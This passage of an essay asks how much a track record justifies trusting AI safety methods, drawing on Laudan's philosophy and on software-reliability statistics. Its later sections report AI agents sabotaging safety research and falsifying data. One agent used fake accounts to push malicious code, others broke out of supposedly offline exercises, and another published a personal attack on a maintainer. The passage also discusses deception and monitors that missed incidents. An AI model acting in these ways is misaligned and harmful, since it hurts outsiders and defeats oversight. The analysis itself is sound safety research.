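
Some of the evidence that persuaded other doctors to use blinding was poor. In 1955 Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, pooled 15 trials with 1,082 patients and reported that placebos had given about 35% of them satisfactory relief. If expectation had that large an effect, nobody could trust an unblinded result. But Beecher's figure was probably too high, because he had not subtracted the patients who would have recovered anyway. Blinding remained uncommon until doctors gradually accepted random assignment of patients to treatments in the second half of the century.

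The early users' justification was mainly a well-supported belief about a source of error and an argument that blinding removes it. A record of successes would have been hard to compile, because to count how often blind trials reach the right answer about a drug, doctors would have needed a better way of finding out which drugs work, and they had none. Guillaumin describes the trial's history as a growing understanding of *why* this kind of test is the best so far. That seems right, but it fits badly with his own definition of a standardised rule, which depends on past successes and wide acceptance.

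The double-blind trial is also an example of Guillaumin's other situation, in which a proven method stops working. Holman (2015) points to mounting evidence that trials designed as double-blind do not stay blind, and examines a trial of antidepressants. Patients may guess from the side effects that they are taking the real drug, and their expectations can then distort the result again. Or they may guess because they feel much better, which is not a defect in the trial. Holman argues that statistical analysis can separate these causes. Researchers can look for such a repair because they know what blinding is supposed to prevent, and they would not know where to start if they had only a list of successful trials.

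### Support from theories and from more general rules

This suggests a reply to Guillaumin, who assumes that a naturalist's evidence for a method has to be the method's own past successes. In the passage he quotes, Laudan asks whether we have *or can find* evidence that a means serves its aim, and that evidence can come from sources other than the method's record. Laudan also holds that facts, methods and aims can support one another, so accepted facts about suggestion could support blind trials before anyone had run many of them. Sankey notes that scientists who take up a new aim may have to develop new methods to suit it.

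Such support is only as good as the theory behind it. Franklin's commissioners showed that belief produces sensations, which was enough to justify blinding even though they could not explain how it happens. An argument that a new training method will make a model honest usually depends on assumptions about how training shapes the model's goals, and these are much harder to demonstrate.

A naturalist can also support a new method by appealing to the record of a more general rule. When the commissioners investigated Mesmer, people had long learned about causes by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same, and blindfolding subjects was a way to do that. Laudan held that rules of method range from very general to very specific, so the record of an old general rule can support a new specific one.

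But any new method falls under several general rules, and their records may differ. Confession training, for example, falls under the rule of rewarding honesty separately from performance, and also under the rule of trusting a training method because its first tests went well. A cautious researcher may trust the second rule much less than the first. Darwin's difficulties with Newton's principles suggest that even rules with a very distinguished record may not work in a new field.

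### Pursuing a method and accepting it

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Laudan distinguished between accepting an idea, which means treating it as if it were true, and pursuing it, which means working on it to see what it can do. He applied the distinction to research traditions, families of theories with shared assumptions and methods. He argued that scientists should accept the tradition that has solved the most important problems so far, but that it is rational to pursue a tradition that is making faster progress than any of its rivals, where progress means that its theories are getting better at solving problems. Galileo's physics at first solved fewer problems than Aristotle's, but it was gaining quickly, and Laudan thought that was reason enough to work on it. *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (von Eckardt, 1990) summarises and criticises this test for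 pursuit.

A rate of progress is itself a kind of record, because it requires results from at least two different times. A method that nobody has tried has no results, so Laudan's test covers methods in Guillaumin's middle grade but not those in the lowest.

The distinction between pursuit and acceptance is still useful without the test, and it makes Guillaumin's most permissive claim more reasonable. He says people may *try out* any means if there is no justified reason against it, which is close to a rule for pursuit. A laboratory can sensibly spend three weeks testing an odd idea on a small model because somebody finds it promising. Approving the release of a powerful model because of that idea would be acceptance, which requires evidence.

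Laudan did not think that accepting a theory required believing it. In *Philosophy of Progress* (1978), he listed the supposed link between acceptance and belief among the traditional assumptions his book had rejected. Separating them may suit a physicist, who can use a theory for years without deciding whether it is true. It helps much less with safety, because someone who approves a release takes the same risk whether she believes in the safety method or only acts as if it works.

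Pursuing a method can be risky too. Doctors can't finish a drug trial without giving the drug to patients. Similarly, to learn whether a method keeps a very capable model under control, someone eventually has to build one and try the method on it.

### Aims that nobody can recognise as reached

Comparing, presuming and pursuing all assume that researchers will recognise success if they achieve it. Laudan wrote in *Science and Values* that even a clearly defined and highly desirable goal "cannot be rationally propounded" if we have no criterion for detecting that we have reached it or are getting closer.

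Cíntora (1999), in *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims*, lists three ways in which Laudan thought an aim could be utopian. Logic or the laws of nature may make it impossible, it may be too vague to define, as Laudan thought simplicity and elegance often were, or there may be no criterion for telling when it has been achieved. Guillaumin adds that lacking a criterion is different from lacking a means. For example, a climber who doesn't know the route lacks a means of reaching the top, but she can still tell when she is there.

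"The model has no hidden aims" is a worrying case. It may be too vague, because people disagree about what counts as an aim in a neural network. Even if they agreed on a definition, a search could find a hidden aim, but we should expect it to find nothing both when the model has no hidden aims and when it hides them well. Olsson (2014), in *Goal Rationality in Science and Technology*, calls two goals *end-state evaluation equivalent* if a person who has reached one of them can't tell which. "The model has no hidden aims" and "the model passes every audit we have" seem to be such a pair.

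It is also hard to tell whether we are getting closer to the aim. Suppose auditors find hidden aims in 10 out of 100 models one year and in 5 out of 100 the next. If they caught 80% of them in both years, the real number fell from about 12.5 per hundred to about 6. If the newer models hid their aims better and the auditors caught only 40% in the second year, the real number stayed at 12.5. The auditors' counts are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to measure progress unless we know how the detection rate has changed.

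Taken strictly, Laudan's condition would forbid anyone from adopting the aim, which seems too harsh. Cíntora objects that Laudan never makes clear whether a criterion must be infallible. Laudan concluded that truth fails the condition, although scientists have fallible ways of telling that a theory is false. Auditors likewise have fallible ways of telling that a model *does* have a hidden aim. Cíntora also defends ideals that people can approach but never reach. Olsson discusses one such ideal, Sweden's policy that in the long run nobody should be killed or seriously injured in traffic. Swedish officials can count deaths and injuries to see whether they are falling, but auditors have no comparable count of hidden aims.

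A laboratory could give up the larger aim and try only to pass audits. Olsson rejects a similar move by the philosopher C. S. Peirce, who argued that inquiry aims only at settled belief because people can't tell which of their beliefs are true. Olsson imagines a device that detects a dangerous pollutant but sometimes misfires. Its users can't tell whether it has worked, but using it successfully is still a better goal than just using it, because that goal motivates people to try harder. AI laboratories have a further reason to keep the larger aim, since a laboratory that wanted only to pass audits could succeed by making them easier.

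Olsson's solution keeps the demanding goal and puts more exact ones beneath it. Beneath "no hidden aims", a laboratory could put "no hidden aim of a kind that our auditors find nine times out of ten when we plant it ourselves". People can check, at least fallibly, whether they have reached that goal, and a method can build up a record of reaching it. How much evidence that record provides about the demanding goal depends on whether hidden aims that arise by accident resemble the planted ones, and nobody can find that out from the planted ones alone.

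## How much a run of successes proves

Suppose a laboratory plants hidden aims in its own models and the auditors find every one. The laboratory needs to know how long this run of successes must be before it is good evidence that the auditing works. Engineers who assess the software in nuclear reactors and aircraft have worked on this problem for decades, and their results are mostly discouraging.

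### From an unbroken run to a bound

Engineers use the word *demand* for an occasion on which a system has to work, such as an emergency in which a reactor must shut down. The failure probability per demand, p, is the chance that the system fails on one such occasion. If demands are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances on the next, a system passes n of them in a row with probability

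(1 − p)ⁿ.

A system that fails once in a thousand demands on average passes 100 in a row about 90% of the time, so 100 passes are very weak evidence against a failure rate that high. It passes 1,000 in a row 37% of the time, and 4,603 in a row just under 1% of the time. After 4,603 passes, either the failure rate is below one in a thousand or the testers have seen something that had less than a 1% chance of happening. Statisticians call this 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand.

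Confidence C that the failure rate is at most p requires at least ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p) consecutive passes. For small p, this is about 4.6/p for 99% confidence and 3/p for 95%, so lowering the bound by a factor of ten requires about ten times as many passes.

The probability that a system with 4,603 passes is good enough depends partly on how common good systems were to begin with. Imagine 1,000 systems, of which one never fails and the other 999 fail on average once in a thousand demands. If testers put them all through 4,603 demands, the perfect one passes, but so do about ten of the others. A system that passed is therefore still probably a bad one, rather than 99% likely to be good enough.

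A run of this length is feasible for some systems. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes how British regulators licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. The software in its main protection system was originally supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because the plant also had a simpler hardware protection system. The regulators accepted the weaker figure because engineers had built and analysed the software carefully. Extensive testing, designed to resemble real operation, supported that figure with high confidence, but only after the reactor had been licensed.

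### The chance that the run continues

A Bayesian statistician begins with a *prior*, which assigns probabilities to the different values p might have, and revises it as results come in. The uniform prior treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Under it, the chance of passing n demands in a row is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all these values, which is 1/(n + 1). Similarly, the chance of passing n + m in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing one by the other gives the chance that a system with n passes behind it will pass m more:

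(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

For a single further demand this is (n + 1)/(n + 2), known as the *rule of succession*. Engineers still use it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) applies the corresponding estimate of failure, 1/(n + 2), to a rare traffic scenario re-enacted 1,000 times on a test track. If a car handled all 1,000 correctly, the estimated chance of failure would be 1 in 1,002.

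The uniform prior also makes it 99% probable that p is below one in a thousand after 4,602 passes, the figure that Bishop and colleagues give. (The calculation without a prior needed one more.) That sounds reassuring, but the chance of a longer clean run falls quickly:

| Further demands after 4,602 passes | Chance that all of them pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.98% |
| 46 | 99% |
| 500 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 82% |
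| 4,602 | 50% |

Under this prior, a run of n successes gives only slightly better than an even chance of n more, whether n is 50 or 5 million. So a company that tests a model on 10,000 conversations and then releases it to people who have 10 million conversations with it has learned very little about whether it will fail in any of them.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, apply the same rule to methods of developing software, counting each use of a method as one demand. If confession training has worked on all five models a laboratory has tried it on, someone who had no opinion about the method beforehand would put the chance that it works on the sixth at 6/7, or about 86%. Littlewood and Strigini thought this calculation was probably optimistic, since it assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones. They also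 doubted that developers who claimed to know more beforehand could usually support that claim.

Collecting more data on each of the five models would help less than one might expect. *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence* (Littlewood and Wright, 1995) considers three software products that have each handled 10 million demands without failing. Under most of the priors it tries, a fourth product of the same kind has only about a 75% chance of doing the same. If the fourth product had itself handled 10 million demands without failing, its chance of handling 10 million more would be above 90%, even with no information about the other three. The 30 million demands on the older products establish very well how reliable those three are, but three products give little evidence of how much such products vary. The priors that gave a much higher figure than 75% assumed from the start that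 the products were very reliable.

### One failure in a billion hours

The safety target quoted most often in this literature is that catastrophic failures of an airliner's critical systems must occur less than once in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini report, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

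Showing by testing that a system meets the target would take a very long time. If we measure hours instead of demands and start with a similar lack of opinion about the system's reliability, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for t more hours without failing. For an even chance of a billion more hours without a failure, testers would therefore have to see the system run for a billion hours without one, which is about 114,000 years. With 1,000 copies running day and night, the test would take about 114 years.

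Repairing faults as they appear helps less and less. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command-and-control system whose developers fixed it after each failure. After 20,567 units of running time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 490 units. After 74,364 units, it was 1,054. The system had run 3.6 times as long but was only slightly more than twice as reliable. This happens because testers first find and remove the faults that show up most often, so the remaining ones show up rarely and removing one makes little difference. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

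Strong prior beliefs can make up for a short track record, but then the conclusion rests almost entirely on those beliefs. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, a person who sees a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure concludes that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the person must already have put the chance at 46%, so the test raised it by four percentage points.

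### Driverless cars

A driverless car's safety target is easier to test than an airliner's, because human drivers set a lower standard and a fleet covers many miles. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, calculated how many miles driverless cars would need to drive to show that they are safe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains the calculation. American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million, the number of miles the cars must drive without a death before one can say with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing that they are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, during which some deaths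 would be expected.

When Zhao and colleagues wrote their paper, the driverless-car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and over 10 billion in simulation. Driving 20 million miles without a death would show only that the death rate was below about 15 per 100 million miles, which is 14 times the human rate.

Developers can learn about less serious crashes much sooner. If some kind of crash is 100 times as common as deaths, the same comparison takes a hundredth of the miles. However, a car that has fewer minor crashes than a human driver might still have more fatal ones, if it handles ordinary traffic well and some rare situation very badly.

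### Assuming the worst that fits the evidence

The uniform prior is a definite and rather strange assumption, though it looks neutral. It implies, for example, that a system is as likely to fail more than half the time as less than half the time. Assessors seldom have evidence for that or for any other complete prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, they specify only the parts of a prior that they can defend. Of all the complete priors that include those parts, they then use the one that gives the least favourable result.

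Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, explains why the chance that a safety claim is wrong matters so much. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models meet the certificate's claim of at most a one-in-10-million chance of an accident per flight, but the other 10% have a chance of one in 100. A passenger who doesn't know which kind they are boarding faces a risk of about one in 1,000. Nearly all of this risk comes from the possibility that the certificate is wrong, so making the certified limit ten times stricter would hardly change it.

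A few successes can greatly reduce a worst-case estimate of failure. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, an expert is 99% sure that p, a system's probability of failure on each demand, is below 0.0005, and says nothing about the remaining 1%. In the worst case, that 1% is the chance that the system always fails, so the expert has to plan for a failure probability of 0.0105. After 50 demands without a failure, a system that always fails is ruled out, and the figure drops to 0.00057. But no number of further successes can bring it below 0.0005, because the expert never said how far below 0.0005 p was likely to be.

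This limit disappears if the expert can give some probability that the system never fails at all. Strigini and Povyakalo, in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, combine that probability with a run of successes. Call it θ. With the remaining probability, 1 − θ, the system has a flaw, and the expert says nothing about how often the flaw causes failures. Let x be the chance that a flawed system passes n demands in a row, so that it passes 2n in a row with probability x². Before any testing, the chance of n passes is θ + (1 − θ)x, and the chance of 2n passes is θ + (1 − θ)x². The chance of n more passes after the first n is therefore

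(θ + (1 − θ)x²) / (θ + (1 − θ)x).

Since x could be anything from 0 to 1, a conservative assessor uses the value that makes the ratio smallest. That value is x = √θ / (1 + √θ), which gives a ratio of 2√θ / (1 + √θ). Allowing flawed systems to differ from one another only raises the ratio.

| Prior confidence θ that the system never fails | Worst-case chance of n more successes after n |
|---|---|
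| 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 0.997 |

With θ = 0.5, the worst flaw has a 41% chance of staying hidden for n demands. A flaw that caused failures more often would probably have shown up already, and one that caused them less often would be less likely to cause a failure in the next n. The formula no longer contains n, so the table is the same for five demands as for 5 million.

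The guarantee of 0.83 is much higher than the even chance under the uniform prior, and it requires only that the expert think perfection as likely as not. If θ is close to zero, the guarantee is too. The guarantee is higher for shorter future runs. With θ = 0.5, the worst-case chance of a further run of successes one-tenth as long as the first is 0.97, which is a reason to expand a system's use in steps.

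### Where the prior confidence comes from

Testers need a value for θ before they count the successes, so they can't get it from the successes themselves. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, think that in aviation it comes from the checks engineers make on software before it flies. The industry's standard sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the least critical of the four levels the paper lists. None of these objectives measures how often the software fails. Rushby and colleagues argue that meeting more of them gives more confidence that the software has no faults that would cause a serious failure.

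They suggest two ways to quantify this confidence. One is to ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of a mistake those objectives should have caught. The other is to count how many such systems have been in use without such a failure, which would base θ on the track record of the checks themselves. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that the field was not collecting this kind of evidence, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. A short record of successes can therefore be enough, but only when it is backed by a longer record or a good argument of another kind.

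Engineers can plausibly hope that a simple shutdown system they have verified line by line is perfect, but a large language model will sometimes fail. Driverless cars raise the same difficulty, so Zhao and colleagues require prior confidence that the car meets a demanding target rather than that it is perfect. If an assessor starts out 90% sure that a car is at least 100 times as safe as a human driver, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as the human. This is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who starts out only 10% sure needs 476 million miles. No amount of driving can show the conservative assessor that the car is safer than the target, for the same reason that Bishop and colleagues' expert could not get below 0.0005.

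An assessor who is 90% sure before the first test mile needs good reasons. For a car, these might include a simple backup system that can stop it and that engineers can verify by conventional means. It is much less clear what would justify 90% confidence that a new training method has made a model honest.

### What a single failure does

All these calculations assume an unbroken run of successes, and a single failure can invalidate them. If the expert has said only how likely the system is to be perfect, one failure rules out perfection and leaves no other claim to rely on. The worst-case chance of future success is then zero, even after a million successes. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) defends this result against the complaint that it is too harsh, arguing that it only reflects how little the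 expert had claimed about the system. An expert who wants to keep some confidence after a failure needs evidence beforehand that the system is very reliable even if it isn't perfect.

They also calculate how many demands an assessor needs to be about 99% sure that the next 46 will pass. An assessor who accepts the whole uniform prior needs 4,602 without a failure. One who accepts only three of the probabilities it implies needs between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on which three. If one demand fails, the totals rise to 9,229 for the first assessor and between 52,000 and 63,000 for the more conservative one.

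Salako and Muhammad cite a result of Littlewood and Wright that, after a fault is fixed, keeping the failure in the count and assuming the fix changed nothing is more cautious than restarting the test from zero, even though restarting discards all the earlier successes. A developer who restarts after every failure will eventually get a clean run by luck. Under the uniform prior, if the first demand fails, a system whose test is restarted can pass after 4,603 demands in total, less than half of the 9,229 it would need if the failure were kept in the count.

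### What breaks the sums

Correlated tests provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. Suppose a red team writes 46 attacks and makes 100 slight variations of each. If the model always handles all variations of an attack in the same way, 4,600 passes provide only as much evidence as 46, and the 99% upper bound on its failure probability is about one in ten instead of one in a thousand.

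If testers merely suspect that results are correlated, more successes can eventually make them *less* confident. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), conservative confidence in a bound rises at first, then falls towards zero as the passes accumulate. An imperfect system with independent results should fail eventually. If it doesn't, the most likely explanation is that conditions have stayed favourable, so the passes are little evidence of what happens when conditions change. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that confidence does not fall in this way if the system may be free of faults, because a perfect system would also produce a very long run of passes.

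Tests also have to resemble real use. If 1% of real demands are of a kind that the testers never tried, the system might fail on all of them. After 4,600 passes, the real failure probability could still be as high as about 1.1%, or 11 times the bound. This is especially a problem for models that can recognise a test, because every real conversation may be of the untried kind.

The calculations also assume a perfect grader. If the grader detects only one failure in ten, the same 4,600 passes show only that p is below about one in 100. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini returned to their argument and wrote that fast computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but that the main doubt was now whether the testing equipment and the grader could be trusted. Automated testing of language models raises the same doubt, because it is easy to run a million more conversations but hard to find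 out whether the grading program has missed a failure.

Changes to the system or its surroundings are harder to allow for. Zhao and colleagues imagine a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough for 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver there. Its makers want to use it in another city. If they are certain that it will be no less safe there, the whole record carries over. If they are 99% sure, they need about 19 million more miles in the new city, and if they are 80% sure, they need 170 million. This last figure is larger than the 69 million that the first city required because the assessor began there with 90% confidence that the car met its target, but for the second city has only the weaker belief that the car is probably no less safe. The same numbers apply to a new version of the software in the old city.

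*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example with less extreme numbers, in which an assessor is 90% sure that a self-driving system will perform no worse in a new setting, where difficult situations are somewhat rarer. A thousand scenarios without a failure in the old setting then provide only as much evidence as about 120 would in the new one.

Finally, the amount of detail in the record matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that watches a self-driving car's decisions and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when it shouldn't or by not intervening when it should, but some records show only that it failed. The paper's assessor starts out 90% sure that the monitor fails less than about once in 9 billion decisions,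 and wants to be 95% sure that it meets a somewhat weaker bound.

Until there is a failure, it makes no difference whether the record distinguishes between kinds of mistake. Suppose the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. To recover the lost confidence, the assessor needs around 10 billion further successes if the record doesn't show which kind of mistake it was, and about 10 trillion if it does. If the assessor thinks it possible that a good monitor would never make that kind of mistake, no number of successes is enough.

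Surprisingly, knowing more makes recovery harder, because a sceptic could have believed beforehand that good monitors almost never make this particular kind of mistake. Seeing one is then strong evidence that the monitor is bad. If the record lists only "failure", this evidence is lost, and even a conservative calculation based on that record can be much too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad recommend that assessors with such a record work out the result for every possible combination of mistakes and use the worst. It would be simpler for an AI laboratory to record whether a model that failed a test misunderstood the question or lied.

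## What record AI safety methods have so far

Developers already publish much about how their models fail, mostly in the system cards released with new models. A figure from a system card adds to a method's record only if we know what the testers counted as a failure and what they compared the method with. It also helps to know who did the checking, since developers usually check their own work.

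### Results across successive models

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, covers tests of the model as an agent that carries out long tasks by itself with software tools. In one test of recklessness, Mythos Preview failed far less often than the older Claude Opus 4.5. In another, testers gave the model the beginning of its own work on a coding task and counted how often it went on to do something destructive.

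The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Mythos Preview would sabotage safety research. The model never started sabotage on its own, but it continued sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 did. The table also includes Apollo Research's test of GPT-6 Astra and a simulated security exercise that Anthropic built after an incident with a later model, Claude Mythos 5.

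| Models, older first | What counted as a failure | Older model | Newer model | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Mythos Preview | Reckless action as an agent | 25.0% | 0.8% | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | Destructive action in a coding task already begun | 40–48% | 18–25% | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | Continuing sabotage of safety research | not stated | about twice the older model's rate | AISI |
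| GPT-6 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra | Falsifying data in a research task | 36% | 0.17% | Apollo Research |
| Mythos 5, then Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | Severely harmful act in a simulated security exercise | about 80% | about 30% | Anthropic |

Most of these rates fell, some by a lot. But Mythos Preview failed less than 1% of the time on one test of recklessness and about a fifth of the time on another, so no single figure describes how reckless it is. The same two models rank in opposite orders in the second and third rows, although both tests seem to start the model partway through misconduct.

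The improvement wasn't steady either. Mythos Preview had good results, but Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5 as an outlier for poor performance on the same behaviours. OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with a model that did worse on two alignment tests, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026). Laudan's rule requires a method to have *consistently* served its aim, but at both companies a worse model followed a better one within the same year.

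A more basic problem is that the table compares successive models, which differ in size, data and several training methods at once, so a lower rate can't be traced to any one change. Isolating a method's effect requires training with and without it, and Anthropic has reported one such comparison. It studied biased reasoning, which it defines as a model's habit of reading evidence in whatever way justifies what it is already doing. When Anthropic added more exercises in good conduct to a model's training, biased reasoning became less common on a test kept out of the training. Laudan's rule can be applied to this kind of result, but there is only one, and the company that invented the exercises also ran the test.

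Harmful compliance, or carrying out a request that a model should refuse, is harder to track across models because the tests keep changing. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes a February 2026 report in which Anthropic found Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 more open to misuse when they operated a computer through its screen. In some cases the models knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. Newly developed tests revealed this after Opus 4.5 was already in public use, so its record of refusing such requests had presumably looked better than it was.

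Developers also monitor models outside tests. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that less than 0.01% of Mythos Preview's outputs involved getting round a restriction, and less than 0.0002%, or one in 500,000, involved clear dishonesty. These rates are impressively low, but they cover only the misconduct that the monitor detected. A rate just under 0.01% would also mean almost 1,000 cases in every 10 million outputs.

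### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 AISI tested how well seven models could break into a simulated computer network. It ran the exercise 122 times, with internet access and without the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which an agent took action against real people or organisations unconnected to the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project, created several false identities, and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

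Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, a count that also appears in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 1 of 35 runs, and the other five models in none of their 44. These rates are rough, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages telling other agents on the same challenge how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution, but AISI adds that agents overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed.

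AISI allowed open internet access in the exercise because it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. Its experts were relying on a record of good behaviour, much like the laboratory that answers "It always has", and a new model did not behave as that record had led them to expect.

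Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the exercise in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested.

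Anthropic's record of its own incidents changed repeatedly over the same summer. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real systems during security exercises that were supposed to be offline. It later went through a set of transcripts the search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Anthropic therefore didn't know about the most serious incident in Opus 4.6's record when it published its report on the model in February, and didn't learn of it until August at the earliest.

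The company also withdrew its first explanation. In July it had said that the models apparently attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the simulation. By September it thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion, and it regretted using what Claude said to make strong claims about what Claude believed. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

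Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Four incidents in 481 million is less than one in 100 million, whereas Mythos 5 overstepped in about one in five runs of AISI's exercise. Neither figure is the failure rate of Anthropic's training. Few of the 481 million transcripts can have combined a hard hacking task with a live connection and no filters, as all of AISI's runs did. Calculating a failure probability per demand also requires deciding which occasions count as demands, and nobody has decided that for "does not harm outsiders while pursuing a task".

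It is also unclear which safety methods were at fault. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says that the summer's incidents had different causes but shared a lack of monitoring. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been properly cut off from the internet. That is probably right, but it means that a good barrier can hide a weakness in training, because the same models with the same dispositions would have had a cleaner record if the barriers had worked.

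More cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and reaching data that a fee or an access token was supposed to protect. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents. Still, a model that works around a restriction has failed to stay within its instructions, even if no one is harmed.

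AISI wrote in August that it had no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. However, an agent has targeted a stranger in ordinary use at least once. Anthropic reports that a volunteer on matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs, rejected code from an autonomous agent, which then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

### A test that stopped a release

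Testing methods have one success from the same period. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company saw high levels of deception in the model and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back. The model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported what it had done.

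A company has strong reasons to want its new model to pass alignment tests, so a failing result that stops a launch is more believable than a pass. The episode is good evidence that these tests can find problems and that a developer will sometimes act on the results.

The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 after a safety test is hardly any evidence of how often such tests miss faults. Suppose a developer builds 20 models, and 5 of them have serious faults. The developer could announce that it had shelved a model whether its test caught all 5 or only 1. With the weaker test, it would also release 4 faulty models, believing they were sound. We also can't confirm that the alarm over GPT-6.1 was justified, since the public will never use the model.

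At least one failure of these methods is public. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. The company had never run a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. It has since added one, which should catch a repeat of this failure but may do little to catch new kinds.

Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The anti-hacking filters it ships with a released model would have blocked all three, and a filter for dangerous autonomous actions would have blocked two. A newer type of monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning after the fact, caught two of the incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic already understood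 these incidents when it ran the checks, and catching new ones is much harder.

OpenAI chose the tests for GPT-6.1, read the results and decided whether to release it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company for the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

### Defences that failed after publication

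Defences against adversarial inputs (inputs designed to make a model fail) have the longest relevant record. Early adversarial inputs were photographs with changes that were too small for people to notice but led a program to mistake one object for another. More recent ones include jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its rules. Researchers have proposed many defences, usually with test results showing that they work, and other researchers have repeatedly broken them.

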